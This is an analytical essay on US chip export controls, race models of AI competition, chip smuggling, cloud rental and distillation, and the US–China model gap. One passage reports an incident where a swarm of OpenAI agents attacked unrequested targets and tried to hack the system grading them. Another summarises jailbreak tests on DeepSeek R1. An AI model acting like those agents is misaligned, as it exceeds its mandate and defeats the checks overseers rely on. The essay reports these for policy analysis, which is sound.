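A buffer is also more useful at some times than at others. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei said that the pause some people proposed in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compared studying them for alignment problems to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and argued that models in 2026 could teach researchers far more. On this view, the United States should have preserved its lead in the early years and should use it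 now. But he also wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, so a month's delay now gives up more progress than it would have in 2023.

### Holding a rival back instead of speeding up

Amodei told Schneider that a country can stay ahead by accelerating or by holding back its adversary. Accelerating leaves less time to be careful. Export controls ease that trade-off by widening the gap without requiring the country to move faster, although he expected that the United States would also need to accelerate somewhat.

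Suppose American developers will reach a dangerous level of capability in three years and Chinese developers in three and a half. If the Americans speed up and get there in two years, their lead grows from six months to eighteen, but they have a year less to learn how to control their systems. If export controls instead delay the Chinese developers by a year, the lead also grows to eighteen months, and the Americans keep their three years.

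This is the strongest part of the case, because it means someone who wants AI development to slow down everywhere can support the controls without contradiction. In practice, though, the controls can speed up American developers, because chips that Nvidia may not sell to China can go to American data centres. The example also leaves out how China might respond, such as by building its own chips or treating the United States as more of an enemy.

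### Anthropic's 12 to 24 months

In May 2026 Amodei's company, Anthropic, published *2028*, a paper describing two possible versions of that year. In one, the United States has closed the loopholes through which Chinese developers obtain chips, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. Anthropic says this would give democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules for frontier AI. In the other, Washington has left the loopholes open or loosened the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic estimated that American models were "at least several months" ahead when it wrote the paper, so it was asking for a considerably longer lead than it believed the United States had.

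Anthropic gives two reasons why a close race would discourage caution. Companies in both countries would feel more pressure to release models quickly without prudent testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. These are predictions about incentives, and the paper gives no examples of a company that skipped a test because of a Chinese rival. They are still plausible, and politicians who oppose AI regulation do cite China as a reason.

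But American companies would still compete with one another if every Chinese developer disappeared, and in September Amodei blamed commercial incentives for a race to the bottom. He argued in the ChinaTalk interview that a law can bind all the Western companies at once, whereas no authority stands above the United States and China. The buffer argument therefore depends on Congress to regulate American companies as well as on export controls to hold back Chinese ones.

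The paper is vaguer than the interview about how to use the lead. It doesn't specify how many months should go to safety, and in its favourable scenario the lead is still growing in 2028. A country using its lead to be more cautious would expect the lead to shrink, or at least to grow more slowly. Anthropic attributes the growth to a cycle in which more compute allows more experiments, which produce better methods, and better models then help build their successors. A lead that keeps growing this way is closer to Amodei's January 2025 hope of turning a temporary lead into a lasting one than to his idea of a buffer.

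### Chinese developers' safety record

Anthropic also argues that it matters who develops advanced AI first because Chinese developers take fewer precautions. It cites a 2025 count in which only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results. None had published evaluations of whether their models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

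According to Anthropic, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, tried a common jailbreaking technique on a version of DeepSeek's R1 released in May 2025. Jailbreaking means wording requests so that a model ignores its restrictions. In Anthropic's account, R1 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models in the test. In April 2026 an independent assessment found that Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, failed to refuse weapons-related requests far more often than leading American models did.

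Anthropic competes with these companies and selected the evidence for a paper that calls for tighter controls. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers the export rules. Neither fact makes the results wrong, and small choices in the test can't explain a gap between 94 and 8 percent. Publication is a weaker measure because a company can test its models without publishing the results.

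Jailbreak tests mainly show how easily people can misuse a model. They are much less useful for judging whether a developer could lose control of a more advanced system, the danger that most concerns many safety advocates. The clearest warning of 2026 about that danger came from an American company. In his September essay, Amodei described an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that was grading them. He added that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

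Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads them can remove the developer's safeguards. Anthropic lists this as a further danger, though it notes in the same paper that Chinese developers seem to be moving towards keeping their best models private.

Chip controls do not directly improve this record. They delay when a Chinese model with weak safeguards reaches a given level of ability, which gives others time to prepare. A twelve-month delay could help a hospital repair its software before a model that finds security holes becomes freely available. Amodei told Schneider that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods, which would address the weak safeguards more directly.

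### A formal model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) put the argument in mathematical form before the controls existed. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Jason Matheny had also worked. The paper models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

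The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. At a safety level of 0.4, the chance of disaster is 60 percent. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much each team dislikes a rival's victory. At an enmity of 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

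Now suppose the teams know one another's capabilities. L is the capability gap between the best team and the second, and s is the leader's safety level. The second team can either let the leader win or try to win.

- If the leader wins, its AI succeeds with probability s, and the follower values that success at 1 − e. The follower's expected value is s × (1 − e).
- To win, the follower has to make up the gap by cutting its own precautions to just below s − L. Its expected value is then about s − L, the probability that its own AI succeeds.

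The follower will cut corners to overtake when s − L is greater than s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s × e being greater than L. The leader would like to take every precaution, because its own expected value rises with s. But if it goes beyond the point where the follower finds it worthwhile to overtake, it loses. So it stops there:

leader's safety = L ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the formula gives a safety level of 0.4. At that level, the follower gets 0.2 whether it lets the leader win (0.4 × 0.5) or overtakes (0.4 − 0.2), so it gains nothing by cutting corners. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the follower would get 0.3 from letting the leader win and 0.4 from overtaking, so it would cut corners.

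The table applies the formula to a few invented cases. The numbers are an illustration and estimate nothing about the United States or China.

| Case | Lead (L) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before controls | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Controls raise only the lead | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Controls also raise enmity by half | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 60% |
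| Controls raise enmity further | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 62.5% |
| Controls raise only enmity | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |

In the fourth case, the lead would have grown, as supporters of the controls claim, and relations would have worsened, as critics claim, but the leader would take slightly fewer precautions than before. In this model, controls improve safety only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity, so measuring only one of the two can't show whether controls help.

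### What the model assumes

The formula measures a lead in units of the whole advantage a team would gain by dropping every precaution. If full precautions delay a developer by six months, as in Amodei's example, his two-year lead equals four units, and the leader can be completely safe at any enmity up to 1. If they take two years, a seven-month lead is about 0.29 units, and at an enmity of 0.5 the leader's safety is only about 0.58. Much therefore depends on how long it takes to make an AI safe, and Amodei's figure has risen from six months to a year or two.

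In the model, once the lead is as large as the enmity, increasing it further does not improve safety. The model therefore supports seeking a sufficient lead rather than one "as large as possible".

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the leader uses its whole lead for precautions. In their model, a team gains nothing from finishing earlier than necessary, or from being two years ahead instead of one. Real companies earn money by releasing products early, and governments may want a large lead for its own sake. A leader with such goals may choose less safety than L ÷ e, the most that its lead permits.

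The assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that the race then ends, fits the fear of a single system that escapes control. It fits misuse poorly, since a carelessly built model released a year later can still help someone build a weapon. Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it implies a finish line, and describes a continuing contest instead.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out two cases in which teams know less. In the first, each team knows only its own capability, and in the second, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The lead appears in neither formula, because a team that can't see the gap can't react to it. The risk is lowest in the second case, which surprised the researchers. American and Chinese developers publish models and test scores, so they probably know enough about one another for the lead to matter. But a policy that raises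 enmity reduces safety in every version of the model, including these two.

The formula also uses the gap between the best team and the second-best. If the two best developers are both American, pushing a third-place Chinese developer further behind changes nothing. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity. If enmity differs between rivals, then by the same derivation the leader's safety depends on the rival with the smallest ratio of gap to enmity. A friendly competitor one month behind could limit the leader's safety less or more than a hostile one six months behind. If the friendly competitor limits it more, a law binding both American companies would do more for safety than another chip rule.

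### When a lead can raise the risk

Another model gives less support to the case for a lead. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states competing to use a risky technology and mentions the American chip restrictions as a current example. Each state's knowledge grows over time, partly by chance, so the one behind may catch up. In each period, a state can wait until it understands the technology better, use a cautious version, or use a more powerful version that is more likely to cause a disaster for both.

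Stafford and colleagues found that a lead usually reduces the shared risk if the two states are only moderately hostile, or if the laggard is too weak to win even by cutting corners. The result reverses when hostility is high and the laggard is fairly capable. Such a laggard knows that it will probably lose if it is careful, so it gambles. The leader may then take more risks too, and the danger would fall if the laggard caught up. Their draft compares this to the end of a running race, where runners who are level may not dare to cheat and those far behind give up, but one who is slightly too far back may take a short cut.

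The two models differ in how they treat the laggard. In the Oxford model, the leader can always set its precautions at a level that makes overtaking unattractive, so desperation never leads the laggard to use a dangerous system. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the laggard can act first with an unsafe version. If they are right, controls that leave China slightly behind and much angrier could be worse than no controls or very effective ones. Which case applies depends on the size of the lead and how hostile the two governments are.

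Their model also gives a reason to doubt that the time a lead buys will reduce risk. Research that makes a technology somewhat safer can tempt states to use a more powerful and dangerous version, just as drivers with better brakes may drive faster. Safety work reduces total risk only once the technology is safe enough, and states reach that point sooner when enmity is high. So months of alignment research could make developers confident enough to deploy systems they would otherwise have kept in the laboratory.

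### Fewer developers and slower progress

Supporters can defend the controls on safety grounds without relying on a long lead, partly because the controls would leave fewer companies able to build the most dangerous systems. In the Oxford model with known capabilities, the average gap between the best two teams is a third of the range of capabilities when two teams compete and a sixth when five do, and a smaller gap leads to fewer precautions. Governments can also watch a small number of developers more easily.

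Armstrong and colleagues found one exception, in which extra teams make the race safer. When each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. They recommended reducing the number of teams through mergers, and reducing enmity by having nations build trust, share technologies and agree on common aims. A chip ban may also reduce the number of serious competitors, but it does so by withholding a technology.

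A further hope is that the controls slow AI progress everywhere, giving safety research in all countries longer to keep up. But if factories can't make enough AI chips to meet demand, a chip that doesn't go to China goes to another buyer, and the world's total compute stays about the same. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) described the best AI chips as in short supply. Progress would still slow overall if Chinese researchers made discoveries that others could no longer use, or if American companies relaxed because their rivals had fallen behind. A lead may also speed progress up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, admitted that when a company like Anthropic is in front, its position "also accelerates the field".

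### Chips as a point of control

Perhaps the most distinctive safety reason for controlling chips is that a government can count them. A model is a file someone can copy in minutes, but training a frontier model takes a huge, visible building full of chips. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, pointed out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the civilian goods that nuclear suppliers control because of possible military use has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

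Belfield proposed using this scarcity to enforce safety rules. Within a country, only companies that accepted government oversight of their largest training runs could accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. These companies would assess risks before training, protect the model from theft, let outsiders test it and report on their use of data centres. An international agency would check that each country's rules met a common standard, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. Countries that failed the checks could not import advanced chips. Governments would start by registering every chip under its own number, then add random audits and later use features built into the chips.

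Current American rules include some of the tools Belfield's agreement would need, such as licences, and the Chip Security Act would add tracking, but the rules serve a different purpose. Belfield's agreement would offer chips in return for safety, and China could join. The American rules sort buyers mainly by country, so a Chinese developer can't earn access by testing its models well. Belfield's scheme would work only if Washington were willing to sell chips to China.

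He also says that control over large collections of chips would matter less if developers found ways to train strong models with much less compute or to spread the work over many ordinary sites, or if China could make enough good chips at home.

A related idea is to use access to chips as a bargaining tool. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argued that China will never accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. This conflicts with the buffer argument, in which the United States slows down because it can remain in first place.

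Amodei also gave a more modest reason in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), which lists chip controls, together with transparency laws and the collection of data on jobs, among policies that "preserve optionality" until the dangers become clearer. A government can lift a ban later, but it can't get back chips it has allowed to be sold. This favours controls when the evidence is uncertain, provided that they don't lead China to become independent of American chips in the meantime.

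### Does the same reasoning justify racing?

People who share the safety advocates' fears most often object that an argument for being ahead easily becomes an argument for going faster. If the United States must lead to be safe, every sign of Chinese progress is a reason to skip another safety test. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a race for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental work at least as well as the most competent people) would carry three dangers. A rival may win. The race may cause a war, because neither side can measure the other's strength or be sure that it isn't about to fall behind. And people may lose control of the AI.

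A state that builds a far superior AI first might dominate all the others, but only if it can control the AI. If it can't, it is no safer than its rivals. Rendall and colleagues also think that China does not yet seem set on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that American talk of a race might provoke one. They want the United States to improve safety on its own and through cooperation.

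Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't stop while China continues, but finds his case for the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which abilities the lead concerns, how large it should be and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. He also sees little reason to expect that the United States could control AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances. Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar complaint in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a review of an earlier Amodei essay, though he supported the export controls. He thought an aggressively adversarial framing was unlikely to lead to good outcomes, and wrote that Amodei had in effect affirmed his commitment to racing.

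Amodei replies that holding a rival back is different from speeding up. He wants the controls so that American developers can slow down, and in September and November 2026 he asked them to do so. He says Anthropic's "Race to the Top" means setting an example that competitors then follow, not building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. He still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

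Restricting Chinese compute does not oblige an American company to train its next model any sooner, so a person can consistently support export controls while opposing a race. This answers the charge against the controls themselves, but it is less convincing about the size of the lead. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, the essay that asked developers to slow down also urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". If the purpose of a lead is to provide time for safety work, some size of lead is enough. Someone who wants the largest possible lead will see every month used for safety as a loss, and will always have a reason to postpone that work.

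## How much the controls have held back Chinese AI

The buffer argument works only if the controls put American developers further ahead than they would otherwise be. A ban on the best chips ought to do that, but Chinese developers still buy the chips that American rules allow, get others from smugglers, rent time in foreign data centres and use chips made in China. Researchers have estimated, with wide margins of error, how much compute each source supplies, and others have measured how far Chinese models trail American ones.

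Because chips differ in speed, most of these researchers count in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same total processing speed. An H20 counts as about 0.15 of an H100, and a B200 as a little more than two.

### Chips bought legally

Chinese companies spent almost $18 billion on Nvidia's H20 chips between their launch in 2024 and the licence requirement of April 2025, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips and models. They bought roughly 1.5 million chips, but the H20 is so slow that these amount to only 220,000 H100-equivalents.

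Records the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026 cover the much faster H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies sought permission to ship 3.4 million of these chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved 879,868, according to Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These four companies, all on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military backing, account for 31 percent of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, questioned whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review.

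Hardly any of the approved chips arrived. All of them together would have added at least 880,000 H100-equivalents, four times what China got from the H20. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told the committee that H200 shipments had begun but were "very few", Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. Nvidia later stopped the shipments, and Beijing had also discouraged companies from buying the chips. So although the decision to sell the H200 was a major change in American policy, it has added very little to China's supply of compute.

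### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. Its 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's compute.

The researchers reached this figure in two ways. First, they added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left the legal supply chain, about 282,000 H100-equivalents in all. Nine tenths of these come from two cases, one involving the Singapore company Megaspeed and the other an indictment alleging that employees of the American manufacturer Supermicro diverted servers. They then lowered the total for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, and raised it for undiscovered smuggling. They assumed that about a quarter of all smuggling had been discovered,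 though they thought the share could be as low as a tenth or as high as four fifths. This produced an estimate of 530,000.

The other method is based on dealers' sales inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Reporters have counted dozens of dealers and asked some of them how much they sell. Multiplying the number of dealers by the likely sales of each, and adding an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, gave an estimate of 700,000.

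Both methods multiply a few observed cases by a guess. The assumption that a quarter of smuggling is detected, for example, draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Other estimates are similar. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and an analyst at ChinaTalk put the total at 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. But ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent.

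Customs statistics offer a more independent check on smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap of more than $3 billion is consistent with large-scale smuggling, but it can't show how many AI chips the servers contained.

### The Megaspeed affair

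Megaspeed is the main test of US enforcement of the export controls. 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, set it up in Singapore in 2023, and it soon became a very large buyer of Nvidia chips, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, an account of a *New York Times* investigation. Megaspeed kept chips in data centres in Southeast Asia and rented their computing power to Chinese customers, which US rules mostly allowed at the time. US authorities suspect that it also sent some of the chips to China, which the rules forbid.

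Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's own inventory of the company's sites came to about 86,000. This gap is part of the reason Megaspeed is suspected of diverting chips to China. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 among the alleged diversions, but its model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China. Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing.

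The Commerce and Justice departments have confirmed the course of their investigation into Megaspeed. Commerce opened it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, American agents and the Singapore authorities inspected Megaspeed's premises, the agents interviewed its executive Alice Huang, and Nvidia put the company on its internal no-sell list. The Justice Department then took over the criminal case. The attorney general said investigators had not decided whether Huang was a spy (MeriTalk, *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*). Singapore has looked into possible false declarations about servers that went through Malaysia, and Malaysia has begun its own inquiry (ETV Bharat, *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI*, 2026). In a joint statement in November 2026, the two departments promised to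 act on any crime that "may have occurred".

Commerce added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist, the Entity List, on 23 November 2026, seventeen months after Nvidia stopped selling to it. It added six linked companies from Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand the same day. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly complained about the delay and asked whether Nvidia had checked who its customer was. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. That explanation fits the record, because Commerce had added no companies to the list since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

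The affair led to the brief resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, a new committee to oversee the company's compliance with export controls, and an inquiry by Democrats in Congress into its influence over the investigation. Commerce lost some control of policy, since the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the remote-access rule that BIS issued in November. The blacklisting will stop new sales to Megaspeed, which Nvidia had already ended, but it won't bring back any chip that has gone to China.

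### Rented chips

Chinese companies can rent computing power instead of smuggling chips. Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that cloud computing is more than sufficient for training frontier models and for most commercial uses, and that buyers need the physical chips only for purposes such as autonomous weapons. Carnegie found solid evidence that Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, rent computing power in third countries.

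The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. That would be about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million in 2027, the Russian technology site ServerNews reported in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

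ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published a week after the November rule, estimates a similar 1.2 million, about as much compute as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk puts this at a fifth of China's total compute but a third of what Chinese developers can use to train their most advanced models, because rented chips sit in much larger clusters than chips made in China. Of the foreign compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants, 94 percent is at three data-centre sites in Johor, Malaysia.

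Nobody outside the cloud companies knows well how much compute China gets through remote access. In April ChinaTalk estimated that it made up more than a third of China's compute, then lowered the estimate to a fifth after building a new model. King (2026) argued in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could already be raising China's compute by more than 60 percent.

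### Adding up the four routes

The estimates below cover different periods, and some chips legally bought before 2024 are missing, so the rows can't simply be added together.

| Route | Estimate | Period | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports, no licence needed | 220,000 H100-equivalents from the H20 | 2024 to April 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Legal imports under licence | 879,868 H200-class chips approved, very few delivered | December 2025 to May 2026 | House Foreign Affairs Committee; Commerce Department on deliveries |
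| Smuggled chips | 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Up to the end of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Remote access | 1 to 1.2 million H100-equivalents | 2026 | Institute for Progress; ChinaTalk |
| Chinese-made chips | Huawei's output is under 4 percent of Nvidia's | 2026 | Epoch AI |

The Institute for Progress puts the total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026. ChinaTalk's figures imply about 6 million, since it counts 1.2 million rented chips as a fifth of the total. Both are far above the 2.7 million that ChinaTalk counted in April. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* was confident only that its number was right to within a factor of ten, although a second ChinaTalk estimate, based on the tasks Chinese companies run, was 2.8 million.

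Despite this uncertainty, Chinese AI depends heavily on American technology by every estimate. The Institute for Progress expects about 65 percent of China's compute in 2027 to come from American-designed chips. Much of that compute comes from chips that American rules were meant to keep out of Chinese hands, or that Chinese companies could use only because the rules did not cover renting.

### What closing the rental route would remove

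Without rented chips, the Institute for Progress's forecast would give China 3.6 million H100-equivalents instead of 4.6 million in 2026, and 6 million instead of 8.8 million in 2027. If growth is steady, a China that kept renting would pass 6 million about five months into 2027. Losing all rented chips would therefore put China about seven months behind at the end of that year.

ChinaTalk also measures the effect as the extra time China would need to reach a given amount of compute, but it counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips. In its model, each ten percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops adds a bit more than a month to China's delay by the end of 2028. For the delay to reach the six months in the article's title, the rule would have to stop roughly half of the rented compute or a little more.

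The rule may stop less, partly because BIS has not stated the factors it will weigh when it reviews licence applications. The exemption for recommender systems could also be large, because the company that runs the two biggest Johor sites gets 69 percent of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. McGuire warned that a broad reading would make the exemption "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". The rule does not clearly cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company might rent capacity in Virginia instead. Some capacity also reaches Chinese companies through intermediaries, and US authorities suspect that Megaspeed is one of them.

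Even so, the first effects came quickly. In early November, Oracle cancelled a lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after American officials expressed concern, before BIS had published the rule. Late that month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Reuters reported that the Chinese developer Zhipu had postponed model releases for lack of advanced chips, and Bloomberg reported that data centres in the region had spare capacity. BIS had also returned applications from ByteDance and Alibaba for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Southeast Asia. Approving them would have roughly doubled the compute that China uses abroad.

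### How far Chinese models trail

Most estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models come from Epoch AI, which combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since 2023, every model at the top of the index has been American. Chinese models have taken an average of seven months to match them, with a range of four to 14 months.

Epoch AI dates each model by its public release. A December 2026 ChinaTalk analysis accepts the estimate of six to seven months but argues that the real gap is about two months longer, because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly.

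Other measures give smaller or larger gaps because they measure different things. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by about four months since January 2026, but this comparison includes open models from any country and covers a much shorter period. On Arena, a site where users choose between two anonymous answers, the best American model scored 1,503 in March 2026 and the best Chinese one 1,464. *United States vs China* (Heffernan 2026), an overview on an investment site, reports this as a 2.7 percent gap. Arena's scale works like chess ratings, and a 39-point difference means that users prefer the American answer about 56 percent of the time, so the two models are close in ordinary conversation.

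Harder tasks separate American and Chinese models more clearly. Heffernan also reports that a joint American and British assessment found Moonshot's Kimi K3 significantly below the newest American models in cyber capabilities. In late November, Tom's Hardware found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Intelligence Index of the firm Artificial Analysis, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests, which lowered the Chinese scores somewhat, and a gap in index points doesn't translate directly into a lag in months.

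### Why distillation narrows the gap

Distillation helps explain how developers with so little compute stay this close. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This takes little compute because the stronger model's owner has already done the compute-intensive part, finding out by trial and error what a good solution looks like.

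Distillation is common and often legitimate. Companies distil their own large models into smaller ones, and the Allen Institute for AI used the method for its open model Olmo 3. CNAS (2026) uses the term "adversarial distillation" for extracting from American systems at scale, without permission, to build models for a foreign adversary or for companies under its jurisdiction. In February 2026 Anthropic reported 16 million such exchanges from China and attributed about 13 million of them to the developer MiniMax. In September it accused Alibaba of a campaign of 151 million exchanges aimed at software engineering and long tasks. According to NDTV, Anthropic also claimed that Moonshot had passed nearly 300,000 of its users' requests to Claude and presented the answers as its own. These counts come from a competitor, and Beijing calls the American accusations groundless.

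ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", after the way a cyclist rides behind another to save energy. Drafting includes distillation, but a developer that trails by a few months also knows which methods have worked and can buy specialised training data for far less than the first customers paid.

American developers have begun to hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training other models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. Hiding the reasoning also does less to protect coding, because distillers can still see the finished program and check it by running tests. ChinaTalk thinks coding is also where Chinese models have gained most from following American ones. Coding may be the worst area for the gap to be small, because models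 that program well can help build their successors and find security holes.

A follower still needs its own chips, because serving a model to millions of people takes compute however the developer trained it. When demand for its models rose, Moonshot nearly ran out of server capacity and stopped accepting new subscribers until it had added more, according to Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*. Anthropic says that effective distillation requires a minimum of compute, so tighter chip controls would weaken distillation too.

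### What the compute advantage is worth in months

The most careful attempt to separate these effects is the Institute for Progress's, which ChinaTalk's December analysis adopts. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese developers rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, the institute expects this advantage to produce a lead of about 13 months. The observed lead is about half that, and the institute attributes the 6.5-month difference to distillation, citing in part experiments that DeepSeek published with R1. ChinaTalk concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work closely. It suspects the true figure is somewhat larger, because distillation is only one way of following that work, but it calls the evidence scarce.

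A factor of 16 is four doublings, so by this estimate each doubling of the American advantage puts Chinese models a little over three months further behind. Closing the rental route completely would remove between a fifth and a third of the compute available to Chinese developers, which would widen the American advantage by about half a doubling. Their models would then fall one or two months further behind, much less than the six or seven months their compute would slip. The effect could be larger for a developer that rents most of its chips, or if having less compute for experiments slows Chinese research more each year.

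By the same calculation, if Chinese developers could no longer follow American ones in any way, today's compute ratio would give the United States only the lower end of the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for. Reaching 24 months through chips alone would take a compute advantage of about 170 to one, unless AI systems speed up research enough for the leader to pull away.

Export controls also account for only part of the sixteenfold American advantage in compute, because American companies have far more money. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Heffernan cites Goldman Sachs projections that the biggest American technology companies will spend $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, and the main Chinese ones $102 billion. If compute were proportional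 to this spending, the American advantage would still be about 7.5 to one. Controls would then explain only about a twofold difference, or a lead of three or four months before accounting for any distillation.

That is probably too low, because Chinese companies would spend more if they could buy the chips they want. The 3.4 million chips in the licence applications would provide about three quarters as much compute as the Institute for Progress thinks China has in total. Companies may ask for more than they expect to receive, but they would not have applied for so many if money were their only constraint.

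### Whether a small gap means the controls have failed

Critics can point out that after four years of controls the gap between American and Chinese models is about half a year, and that China has repeatedly cut it to less than that. NDTV wrote in September that China had continuously narrowed the gap despite the restrictions. On this view, a lead of only six or seven months, despite a sixteenfold advantage in compute, is a small benefit from a policy that has cost Nvidia many billions in sales.

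Supporters answer that the gap would have been smaller still if Chinese companies had been free to buy the best chips. Anthropic quotes an unnamed executive of a large Chinese cloud company calling the effect of supplying controlled American chips to China "huge, really huge". It says other Chinese AI executives also name the shortage of compute as a main obstacle. Anthropic chose these remarks, and Chinese executives have reason to stress scarcity when they want Beijing's permission to import. But such remarks also encourage Washington to keep the controls, which is against the executives' interest.

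The prices Chinese companies pay for chips are better evidence of the controls' effect than their executives' statements. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips resell for up to twice the manufacturer's price, which few buyers would pay if domestic chips served them as well. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, has concluded that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group built recent models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they could only have rented or smuggled. He published this on social media, and outsiders have yet to confirm it. If he is right, China's best models show how badly the controls have leaked, but they don't show that China would do as well without American chips.

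This answer is also weak, because supporters of the controls can blame leaks for any small gap, however long the controls last. A fairer test will come in 2027, if BIS enforces the rental rule and American developers keep up their defences against distillation. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the gap could grow to nine months. The rental rule would add a month or two by the reckoning above, which would be hard to detect in a gap that has ranged from four to 14 months. If distillation matters as much as the Institute for Progress believes, and the new defences hold, the gap should widen by several months, but that change would result from steps that Anthropic and OpenAI can take without export controls.

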